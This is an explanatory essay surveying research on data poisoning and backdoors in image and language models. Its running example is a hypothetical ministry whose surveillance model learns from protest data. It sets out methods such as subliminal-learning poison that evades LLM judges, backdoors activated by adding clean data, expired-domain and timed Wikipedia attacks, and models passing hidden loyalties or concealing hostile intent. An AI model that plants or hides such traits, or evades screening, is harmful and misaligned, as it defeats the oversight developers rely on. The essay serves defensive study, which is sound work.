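In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data unless it makes assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat was therefore a trigger, but the altered pictures were correctly labelled, and a dataset could easily contain pictures of cats in hats by chance.

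A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the whole picture as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows that models trained on clean data can have natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor.

Several hundred of the ministry's photographs labelled "bystander" might show people in green scarves. The scarves may belong to a football club whose fans rarely protest, or informants may have planted the photographs so that organisers can later wear green scarves as a disguise. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases, and then neither the filter nor a reviewer who saw only the pictures could tell the cases apart. Someone would have to find out whether the club exists and who sent the photographs.

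Filters can still be useful despite this argument, because their assumptions are often true. The spectral signatures method relies on the assumption that poison forms a distinct group in the model's features, which is true of simple attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one whose examples change the model most as more are added. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one.

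Their filter used 100,000 small models, each trained on a random part of CIFAR-10, to measure the effect of every example. In a test where 1.5% of the training data was mislabelled poison, the undefended model classified 20% of triggered images correctly. Activation clustering left that figure unchanged, spectral signatures raised it to 31%, and the new filter raised it to 85%. An older method, which assumes that learning the poison does not help a model with clean examples, did about equally well in most of their tests. But that assumption can fail against clean-label poison, and an attacker who knows a filter's assumption can look for poison that breaks it.

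The strongest feature in the ministry's data might be a slogan that organisers really use. A filter that assumes the strongest feature is a sign of poisoning would delete the posts that contain that slogan.

### One poisoned example in a million

Even a filter with sound assumptions has trouble when poison is very rare. The chance that a flagged example really is poisoned depends on the share of poison in the data (p), the share of poison the filter catches (t) and its false positive rate (f):

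P(poisoned, given a flag) = t·p ÷ (t·p + f·(1 − p))

If one example in a million is poisoned, a filter that catches all the poison with a false positive rate of 1% will be correct in only about one of every 10,000 flags. The poisoning rate was similar when Souly and colleagues compromised their largest model with 250 documents among some 155 million, or 1.6 per million. The same filter would flag those 250 and about 1.55 million clean documents. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person 65 years of full-time work. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 in a million. The best filters described above wrongly discard around 5% of clean data, which is some 30,000 times that rate.

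Outlier filters tend to discard genuine examples that are rare, because rare examples lie far from the average, have few neighbours and produce high losses in a model trained on little like them. Deleting everything flagged therefore does more harm than it would if the false alarms were random. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs for good accuracy appear in only a few examples.

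The overall false positive rate can hide this damage. Suppose protest organisers adopt a new way of arranging meetings, and it appears in 500 of the ministry's million items that month. If the filter deletes 300 of them, the ministry loses most of what it could have learned about the new method, yet the false positive rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points. An enforcement system needs these examples most, because the people it watches change their habits to avoid it, and last month's model was already trained on the old ones. A strict filter would therefore help organisers avoid detection even if they had never poisoned any data.

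Even on data without any poison, the filter made by Li and colleagues removed 5% to 10% of each collection that came from a single source, and 20% of a collection that mixed several. The ministry's data would also be mixed, combining posts, camera footage and informants' reports. Li and colleagues warn that a filter may remove more from some sources than from others and so change the make-up of what remains. Posts in a minority language, for instance, might look unusual because there are few of them. The ministry's model would then learn less about that minority and make more mistakes about its members, in either direction.

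Koh and colleagues mention, without testing it, that an attacker could place poison so that the filter throws out especially valuable clean examples. This attack could work even if the filter also removed the poison.

Some filters avoid part of the problem by comparing new data with a reference set, but someone has to confirm that the set is clean. People can also check what the filter flags. If the ministry's 10,000 or so monthly false alarms were short posts, one person could read them in about a week at the pace You and Lowd allowed their students. The reviewer could recognise the new way of arranging meetings and restore those posts.

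The same reviewer might also return poisoned items to the training data. If the filter had caught 225 clean-label poisoned items and the reviewer missed them as often as Zeng's annotators did, more than 190 would go back in, unless the reviewer first checked where each item came from.

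## Language models as data reviewers

A language model can classify a post by its meaning, which an outlier filter cannot do, so it is the closest automated substitute for a human reader. It might correctly classify the 500 posts about a new way of arranging meetings as useful evidence.

### How a model reviews data

A developer writes instructions that describe suspicious content, and a language model, called the judge, applies them to one example at a time, marking each to keep or remove. The wording matters because a poisoned example may look harmless by itself. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a judge that looks for data likely to cause emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from training on a narrow task. The judge is instructed to consider what a model would learn from many examples like the one it is reviewing.

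Developers often do not know what to look for. *Phantom Transfer*, which tested judges against a new kind of poison, addressed this in two stages. The judge first read up to 1,000 random examples together and described any suspicious theme, then checked every example in the dataset against that description. The researchers also tried paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites every example and deletes none. The rewrite should keep the meaning but remove any signal that depends on the exact words.

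The ministry could use a language model to judge all of its million monthly items instead of a sample of 4,000, probably for much less than the roughly $70,000 that human readers would cost. The whole *Phantom Transfer* study cost several thousand dollars, including training more than a hundred models and judging and paraphrasing tens of thousands of examples.

A judge also applies the same instructions to the last item as to the first, without getting tired, but its answers are not fully consistent. They may depend on the order in which the options appear. To cancel any such preference, Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, put every question to the judge twice, with the two possible answers in opposite orders. If a judge has a blind spot, it has the same one for all million items.

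### Poison that a judge catches

Judges did well against older attacks. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* caught every poisoned example in a dataset whose trigger was a made-up word, even with no description of the attack. When given a full description, it caught all the poison in four more datasets and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean examples. A filter based on word counts had found none of the poison in one of those datasets, which was about Israeli dishes. In two others, the attacker had hidden a code in answers to harmless multiple-choice questions, but the judge had the codebook.

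The judge raised far fewer false alarms when it was given a description of the attack. Without one, it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, not much better than the 9.13% of clean images that Zeng's annotators flagged. At that rate, only about one in 313 of the ministry's flags would be correct, even if the judge caught all 250 poisoned items. At 0.07%, the rate with a description, about one in four would be. A judge is therefore far more useful against an attack that someone has already described.

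### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

The new poison in *Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts the original experiments, in which a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Anthropic warned on its research blog that filtering might be unable to stop this even in principle, because the signal seems to lie in subtle statistical patterns.

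That effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model, which makes it less useful to an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* reports a similar effect between different models, using 52,000 ordinary instructions with short answers. Each poisoned dataset favoured one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers trained four main models on the data, asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country", and counted how often it named the planted subject.

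They tested 11 defences that act on the data, one of which was a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. For six of the 11, they trained every model on every subject:

| What happened to the poisoned data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random tenth deleted | 55.7% |
| Word-count filter, ordinary reference data | 51.6% |
| Word-count filter, ideal reference data | 52.8% |
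| Judge with no description of the attack | 53.3% |
| Judge with a full description | 47.7% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 35.9% |

Models trained on clean data named the subject 0.25% of the time.

The fully informed judge was told the subject and how the attacker had made the data, yet flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2%, a smaller share than it flagged in the clean dataset. In the pro-Catholic data, it removed examples such as random passwords and the digits of a credit card number, which look like security risks but are unrelated to religion. The informed judge removed examples more closely related to religion, such as a recommendation of *Silence*, a film about Jesuit missionaries, and an answer that described humans as "soulful".

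Most of the answers, such as one that recommends *Silence*, are harmless. The effect seems to come from a slight bias across thousands of answers, so a judge that examines them one at a time has little to find. The judge also did not identify the theme when it was given 1,000 answers together, although that should have helped.

Paraphrasing worked best, perhaps because it removed some of the tilt. In the pro-British data, for example, it changed "bin liners" to "trash bags". But much of the tilt remained. The researchers suspect that models associate certain subjects with subtle patterns of wording and framing, and that some of these survive paraphrasing, though they could not identify the patterns.

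The other five defences, tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini, included activation clustering and spectral signatures. Four of them left the attack success rate at 30% or more for every subject. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. It reduced the success rate of the pro-Stalin attack to zero but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

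### How much of this applies to a police system

The datasets in these tests were entirely poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the ministry's example, 250 poisoned items in a million make up 0.025% of the data, and at that share this kind of attack would probably have no effect.

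The attacker also wrote the answers that the models learned to imitate. People under surveillance rarely have that much control, because they supply posts and reports while someone else usually decides what the model should learn from them. A contractor who used a language model to write training examples for the ministry would have more control, as would a disloyal official.

The planted trait was a sentiment, which is very different from a failure to recognise certain organisers. The researchers also used the method to make a model claim to be conscious, which it did in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after training on clean data. They did not try to make a model worse at a task.

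How a model is trained also affects its vulnerability. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences written by a model with a preference for cats. A trained model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest version of low-rank adaptation, a cheap and popular method that trains a small add-on to the model. Low-rank adaptation also strengthened the *Phantom Transfer* attack, which had used it on the open models. A ministry that updated its model every month with low-rank adaptation might therefore be more exposed than one that retrained the whole model.

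The judge's poor results are partly due to the experimental design. The same model had already screened the poisoned examples for traces of the planted preference, so it was left to detect what it had missed before. An adaptive attacker with access to the ministry's judge could screen examples in the same way. In a deliberately one-sided test described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data that had passed an automated safety screen could still make a small research model misaligned.

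### Questioning the finished model

A judge can also examine the trained model instead of the data. *Phantom Transfer* tested this by asking models open questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and having a judge decide whether something seemed off. The judge flagged every evaluation of the models poisoned to like Reagan, but also 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated system in which one model questions another and a third assesses the conversation, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

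The researchers then planted a backdoor that made the models favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions were much less effective at revealing this preference, because an auditor who never mentions Reagan sees little of it.

### Would a person have noticed?

The researchers thought their poisoned examples looked harmless, but they did not test human reviewers. Feng and colleagues report that later work found traces of the planted preference in *Phantom Transfer* data, and that people and language-model judges can often identify the preference by reading the data. This finding weakens the case that the poison is invisible. It is consistent with the earlier screening, because a person or a different judge may notice what that screening missed.

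A human reader might notice a pattern across the answers, even if each one could be innocent. The informed judge found something British in about 6% of the pro-British answers, so someone who read 200 of them would see about a dozen such cases and might wonder why so many sounded British and who had written them. The judge flagged only 1.4% of the pro-Catholic answers, or about three in 200.

Amram's experiment suggests that human readers cannot detect some signals. A model received secret instructions to want to harm the user but behave helpfully, and then answered everyday questions about honesty and fairness. After filtering out anything openly suspicious, Amram read many of the answers and found it very hard to see any hidden intention in them.

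Language models did no better when asked for a verdict. Amram measured how often a group of 30 answers from the secretly hostile model ranked as more suspicious than 30 from an ordinary one, which would happen half the time by guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and the model that had written the answers scored 0.36. Amram then used a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, and calculated:

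Λ(x) = log P(x | hostile assistant) − log P(x | ordinary assistant)

Here P(x | hostile assistant) is the probability that the base model assigns to answer x after text describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm its user. Λ is positive if that description makes the answer more likely. One answer is weak evidence, but summing Λ over 30 answers raised the score to 0.94.

This is a different way to use a language model as a reviewer, and it detected something that neither Amram nor the judges could. But to use it, the ministry would need 30 texts from the same source and a specific guess about the author's motive. When Amram replaced the specific description with a general one about "a hidden intention", the method mostly detected that the model had received some special instructions. Amram also tested only text written by models, so the method might help with a contractor's synthetic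 data but not with an informant's reports.

Pairing a person with a model may not help much either. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that researchers hid sabotage in 11 codebases from AI safety research. The best language-model auditor scored 0.77 on the same kind of measure, and people working with a model's help scored slightly lower. This test used code, however, and training data may be different.

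### When the reviewer is the source of the poison

A model that paraphrases data can add its own bias. Gisler and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects such as software updates. A judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 points for the other three animals, and it was not significant for one of those three.

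The content of the sentences made little difference. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18.1 points. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-4.1 nano, in both roles. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in a Llama model, with a preference for tigers.

This could matter in a retraining loop, where the cheapest paraphraser is often last month's version of the same model. If someone had already poisoned that version, it might pass the trait to its successor through the data it cleans. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that writes the data, since inspecting its output does not reveal the problem. The ministry could also use an unrelated model, which would make the transfer less likely but not impossible.

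### Poison that needs clean data

A cautious ministry might test a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it, and admit the batch only if the model behaves normally. This test could fail, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with almost no effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind.

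In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

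With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. Clean data also strengthened a backdoor outside subliminal learning. In a small image classifier, adding clean pictures of handwritten digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours small changes to the original model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to a single name. An ordinary question that mentions Michael then gets an English answer, because it does not involve a list of numbers. The clean examples contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves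 the name as the only explanation. The expected strength of the backdoor, L, is:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), and c is much larger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, the formula gives a strength of about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), the strength stays at 3%.

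The experiments roughly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German backdoor. The attack also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula does not explain why one model learned German from poisoned lists alone once it had 50,000 of them. Clarke and colleagues used small models and made the poison themselves, so it is unclear how often this would happen in a large system.

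If saboteurs sent a surveillance system reports that all contained a certain phrase, the ministry would automatically mix them with thousands of clean reports in the same format. A trial on the suspicious batch alone would leave out the clean data and could miss the backdoor. A better test would train one model on the normal data and another on the same data plus the batch, then compare them. This takes more compute, and the testers would still have to include the phrase in their prompts to trigger the backdoor.

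Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers remove features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, but they have not tested this. The ministry could strip out informants' reference numbers and put every report in the same format. It could not remove a name or a slogan from the text of a report, because the police may want the model to learn from it.

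## Provenance checks, trusted sources and reference sets

The ministry can remove an informant's reference number from its model's training text and keep the number in a separate record. That record is part of the item's provenance, a verifiable history of where the item came from and whether it has changed since. Checking the supplier might stop clean-label poison, which often passes a check on its content.

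### What each check proves

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends using hashes and digital signatures, logging every change and preferring authoritative sources. It wrote the guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter or pixel produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the ministry computes a photograph's hash when the photograph arrives and again before training, matching codes show that the photograph did not change in between.

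A digital signature ties a file to a secret key. A camera or an officer's computer signs the file with the key, and the ministry's software can check the signature without knowing the key. The NSA advises anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision.

The log is append-only, so anyone who alters or deletes an old entry leaves evidence of it. Even resizing a picture creates a new entry. If the database fails its check before a training run, the guidance is to abort the run and audit everything. Software could do much of this by comparing hashes, but someone would still have to find out who altered the files and why.

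A list of permitted sources is the simplest check. China's standard for generative AI uses a version of this check, barring sources with too much forbidden content.

| Check | What a pass proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone first hashed it | Whether it was already poisoned |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed this exact file | Whether that person is honest, or stole the key |
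| Log | Nobody has secretly rewritten the recorded history | Whether the recorded changes were harmless |
| Permitted source | The file came from a source that someone once approved | Whether the source is still trustworthy |

All four checks concern origin and integrity, and none shows that the content is true. According to the NSA, content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, help establish that a picture is authentic but cannot by themselves show whether it is "true".

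The checks still prevent some attacks. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies record all their training data in a tamper-proof way, so that neither a hacker nor an employee can secretly add examples. The company could also search these records when auditing the finished model.

### Expired domains and timed edits

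The best-known demonstration of why provenance matters used image collections from the web. Publishers of these collections often release only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Developers then download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put any picture at the old address.

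In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for expired domains in ten web-scale datasets. An attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. That is roughly 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million captioned pictures. The researchers bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

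Carlini and colleagues also used their own computers to simulate an attack. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The simulated attacker could not change the captions. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

Hashes stop this attack completely if developers check them. The publisher hashes each picture when compiling the list, and the download program discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. Two of the older datasets already came with hashes, but the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one that checked them. After the researchers contacted the publishers, those of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers wrote a hash check for the most widely used download tool.

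However, checking pictures against their original hashes can discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Harmless changes, such as resizing or saving in a different format, also break a match. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can poison a picture without changing that hash.

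A hash gives no protection if the data was already poisoned when the publisher made the hash, because the poisoned copy will match it. Wikipedia releases copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so someone who vandalises an article just before it is copied can get false text into that release permanently, even if a volunteer corrects the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, though edit limits and account bans would probably have reduced that.

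"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or wait before releasing a copy and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The ministry could easily randomise when it collects data, but waiting would help only if someone was correcting the data, so the second defence depends on human reviewers.

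### A true recording of a staged scene

The ministry could avoid these attacks by training only on its own camera footage, its officers' reports and posts supplied directly by social media companies, with every item signed, instead of on the open web. But the system would still have to learn from the behaviour of the people it watches, and they could influence the training data by changing how they behave.

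Suppose the green scarves in the earlier example belong to no football club. Sympathisers who have never protested could wear them past street cameras for months, so that the model learns to associate the scarves with bystanders. Nobody has broken into anything, and every check passes. The footage accurately shows people walking down the street in green scarves, but it cannot show that they wore them to mislead the model.

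*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a paper on the stored memories of AI agents, distinguishes two weaknesses of provenance. Attackers may be able to falsify the label that shows where information came from, and even a correct label may give little protection against harmful content. The ministry can reduce falsification with better keys and logs, but these do not protect against behaviour that attackers stage.

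Staging requires participants to show themselves to the police, and it takes patience. They also don't control the labels, so the plan fails if the ministry has other reasons to classify them as organisers. A pattern of calls, meetings and travel is harder to fake than wearing a scarf, so a model that combines many kinds of evidence would be harder to mislead.

Untrusted information can also acquire a trusted label. *Utility Under Attack* cites Louck's argument that this happens when an agent summarises the information, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when an attacker fabricates corroboration. At the ministry, an officer might copy a rumour from a suspect's post into a signed report. The ministry's own model might label thousands of posts, and those labels would carry the ministry's signature even if someone had poisoned the model. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a compromised model could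 pass a hidden loyalty to its successors through the training data it writes. Forethought suggests treating data generated midway through training with extra caution and using it only after vetting.

One solution is to give every report or label the trust level of its least trusted source. That would avoid overstating trust, but nearly all the ministry's information about suspects comes from suspects or from people who know them, so nearly everything would get the lowest level.

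For data crawled from the web, the NSA recommends relying on agreement between sources, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair. The ministry could similarly require two or three informants to confirm a report. A lone liar would then have little influence, but the ministry would also lose any information that only one well-placed informant has, and several friends could still tell the same lie.

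NSA also says that gradual change in data is more likely to be drift, the ordinary change that happens over time, and that abrupt change is more likely to be a poisoning attack. A police system that relied on this rule would often confuse the two, because a real protest movement can appear within days and patient saboteurs can change their habits slowly.

### Limits on each person's contribution

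If the ministry can't tell honest contributors from dishonest ones, it can limit how much any of them contributes. Suppose an attack needs k poisoned items and the ministry accepts at most c items a month from each person. The number of people or fake identities the attacker needs that month is at least:

identities ≥ k ÷ c

If each person can submit at most ten items a month, an attacker needs 25 identities to supply 250 poisoned items within a month, and 1,000 identities to poison 1% of a million items. The limit therefore works better against attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the data than against backdoors that need only a few hundred examples. If the ministry keeps old data in its training set, five people could also supply the 250 items over five months.

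The formula counts identities because one person may run many accounts. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that random copying would protect Wikipedia less well if vandals used fake accounts to restore their edits. A government has an advantage because it can require an identity document for every account and phone number. That stops one person from posing as 25, but it doesn't stop 25 real people from cooperating. Their main risk is that a larger group is more likely to include an informant.

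Limits also remove useful data. An organiser who posts 300 times a month would contribute only ten posts, although the police presumably want to learn more from that person than from someone who rarely posts. A labelling contractor may supply tens of thousands of labels, so the ministry would have to exempt its most powerful suppliers from a limit meant for individuals. A single street camera records thousands of people, and to limit how often each person appears, the software would first have to recognise them, perhaps with the same model the limit is supposed to protect.

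The strictest limit is to exclude a source altogether. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that when data is collected only from trusted sources, it is difficult to confirm that they are reliable and to find enough good data among them. A source can also change after someone approves it, as the expired domains did. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US intelligence research programme, calls for ways to detect when someone has hijacked a supposedly authoritative source.

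Cutting the riskiest sources can leave a system with little information about particular groups. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 non-English Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one, partly because smaller Wikipedias are copied on more predictable schedules. They add that attackers could look for languages with few moderators. If the ministry dropped minority-language posts for similar reasons, it would protect itself from poison in those languages but lose most of its ability to understand the people who speak them. Organisers could then move their conversations into those languages.

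### One poisoned example in a reference set

Trusted data can also serve as a reference set, which many defences use as the standard for assessing all other data. The set needs only 100 or 1,000 examples, so the ministry could check it far more carefully than the rest of its data.

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when that check fails. They took five defences that rely on reference sets and put some poisoned or mislabelled examples into each set:

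| Defence and measure | Bad examples in the set | Clean set | Contaminated set | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% by guessing |
| MNTD: score for telling poisoned models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% by guessing |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% unrepaired |
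| I-BAU: attack success rate after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% unrepaired |
| MW-Net: accuracy when 20% of training labels are false | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% undefended |

The frequency detector, which looks for unusual fine patterns in images, missed almost all the poison when its reference set contained a single poisoned image. The method for handling false labels was much more robust and remained useful even when a fifth of its reference set was wrong. The damage from errors in a reference set therefore depends on the defence, but a ministry that relied on the most fragile one could lose its protection through one mistake.

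Such a mistake is less likely if poison is very rare. If 250 of the ministry's million items are poisoned and it picks 100 at random as a reference set, the chance of including any poison is about 2.5%. For a set of 1,000 it is 22%. If the ministry drew a new set of 100 every month, the chance of at least one contaminated set in a year would be about 26%, and the software would have no obvious way to identify the month in which it occurred.

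Picking the reference set at random becomes much riskier if the attacker concentrates the poison in a rare label. Suppose 5,000 of the million items carry the label "organiser" and all 250 poisoned items are among them, because the attacker wants innocent people to look like organisers. A reference set has to represent both labels, so the ministry might pick 50 items at random from each. There is then about a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 "organiser" items is poisoned.

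### Finding clean examples automatically

Meta-Sift, the program that Zeng and colleagues developed, selects a reference set from untrusted data without human help. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean examples will predict poisoned ones badly. If a random half of the data trains the model, both halves contain some poison and the model does about equally well on each. The program therefore looks for the split on which a model trained on one part does worst on the other:

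choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over every example z outside B

Here B is the part used for training, θ(B) is the model trained on it, and L is that model's loss on an example. B must contain at least half the data and the same number of examples from each class.

Testing every split is impossible, since even 1,000 examples can be divided in more than 10^300 ways. Meta-Sift instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it probably belongs in the clean part. The program:

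1. trains a model briefly on all the data;
2. uses a second, very small network to turn each example's loss into a weight;
3. goes through the data in batches, adjusting the model to fit the examples with high weights and the small network to increase the loss on those with low weights;
4. repeats the training from several random starting points;
5. scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, averages the weights and keeps the images with the highest ones in each class.

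The random changes to the images help because they usually don't change a model's prediction for a clean image. On CIFAR-10, five training runs took about 100 seconds each.

The resulting sets worked almost as well as truly clean ones. In one test with 5% poison, the frequency detector caught 89.3% of the poisoned images with a clean reference set, 88.5% with Meta-Sift's and 44.9% with a randomly chosen one. Zeng and colleagues also tested their program against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked, had access to all the training data, and added noise to the poisoned images to raise their weights. The weights rose, but all 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose were still clean.

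This is strong evidence that software can replace people in one part of the job, at least for small images. However, the method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in every class, which may be false for a narrow category that the ministry learns about mainly from one dishonest informant. The program also tends to select examples that are easy to predict, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that its selections are unusually consistent. It would probably leave out the 500 posts about a new way of arranging meetings, and a filter that used the selected set as its standard might flag those posts as suspicious.

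Gupta and Passerone's *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes another way to build a large dataset from a small trusted one. The developers of DINOv2, an image model, started with existing curated collections and used software to search 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, ending up with 142 million. This keeps out images that look nothing like the originals, but it may miss clean-label poison, which attackers try to make resemble ordinary images.

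### Twenty-two verified examples

A reference set of clean examples doesn't show what poisoned ones look like. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that an expert who inspects data closely enough to certify some examples as clean will probably also find a few poisoned ones, and that most defences waste this information. Their program uses both kinds of example. In its standard test on CIFAR-10, the expert verifies 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned images.

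Training a model on 22 images would teach it little. The researchers therefore trained a model in advance on a different collection, CIFAR-100, to place images with the same label close together. The program then compares every unverified image with the 22 verified ones and calculates a poison score:

score(x) = Σ g·exp(τ·s) ÷ Σ exp(τ·s)

Both sums run over the verified images. For each one, s is its similarity to the image x, and g is 1 if the expert found it poisoned and 0 if clean. The constant τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. If the score is 0.5 or more, the program removes x.

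Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned examples and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 20 times as much as a clean one, the score is about 0.67, and the program removes the image.

The first tests used clean-label attacks without a trigger, which make a model misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker had poisoned 500 of 50,000 images. In every version of these attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of all the images. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. Against one attack, SAGE and the automated method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* both reduced the success rate to 5%, but SAGE discarded about 900 images and the other method about 20,000.

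The program did less well in other tests. Against four clean-label backdoors, it lowered attack success rates from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but removing them still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. When the researchers picked the clean examples without balancing the classes, the program wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of about 200.

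In the main CIFAR-10 tests, SAGE discarded about 0.5% to 1% of the clean images, much less than the 5% typical of the best outlier filters. If it did equally well on the ministry's million items, it would catch about 240 of the 250 poisoned ones and flag roughly 5,500 to 10,000 clean ones.

Han and colleagues did not test their program against an attacker who tries to evade it. They suggest such an attacker could make the poisoned examples less alike, so that the two known ones reveal little about the others, although this might weaken the attack. They also did not test what happens if the expert certifies a poisoned image as clean.

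### Who verifies the examples

SAGE reduces the expert's work to 22 judgements, but finding two poisoned examples may take much longer. When 1% of the data is poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, an expert who recognises every poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 random images on average to find two. In the ministry's data, the expert would have to inspect about 8,000 items, or more than 57,000 if they missed as much clean-label poison as Zeng's annotators did. Following a lead from an investigation would be much faster, and Han and colleagues mention incident response as one source of verified examples, but a ministry that has dismissed its investigators no longer has that source.

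Meta-Sift could supply the clean examples but not the poisoned ones. The ministry could create those by having software poison some of its data. Gupta and Passerone similarly develop and test their detectors on images altered by three known attacks. With this approach, the ministry would not need an expert each month, but the system would be prepared mainly for attacks that someone has already described.

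The ministry could also buy verified examples from a contractor or a friendly government. People would still be reviewing the data, but they would work for someone else, and the ministry would have nobody able to check their work.

The cheapest option is to keep the reference set the last experts approved before they left. Hashes and signatures would protect that set from tampering for as long as the ministry used it. But the clean examples would gradually stop resembling the population's current behaviour, and the poisoned ones would cover only the attacks the experts had found.

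## Training methods that limit what poison can do

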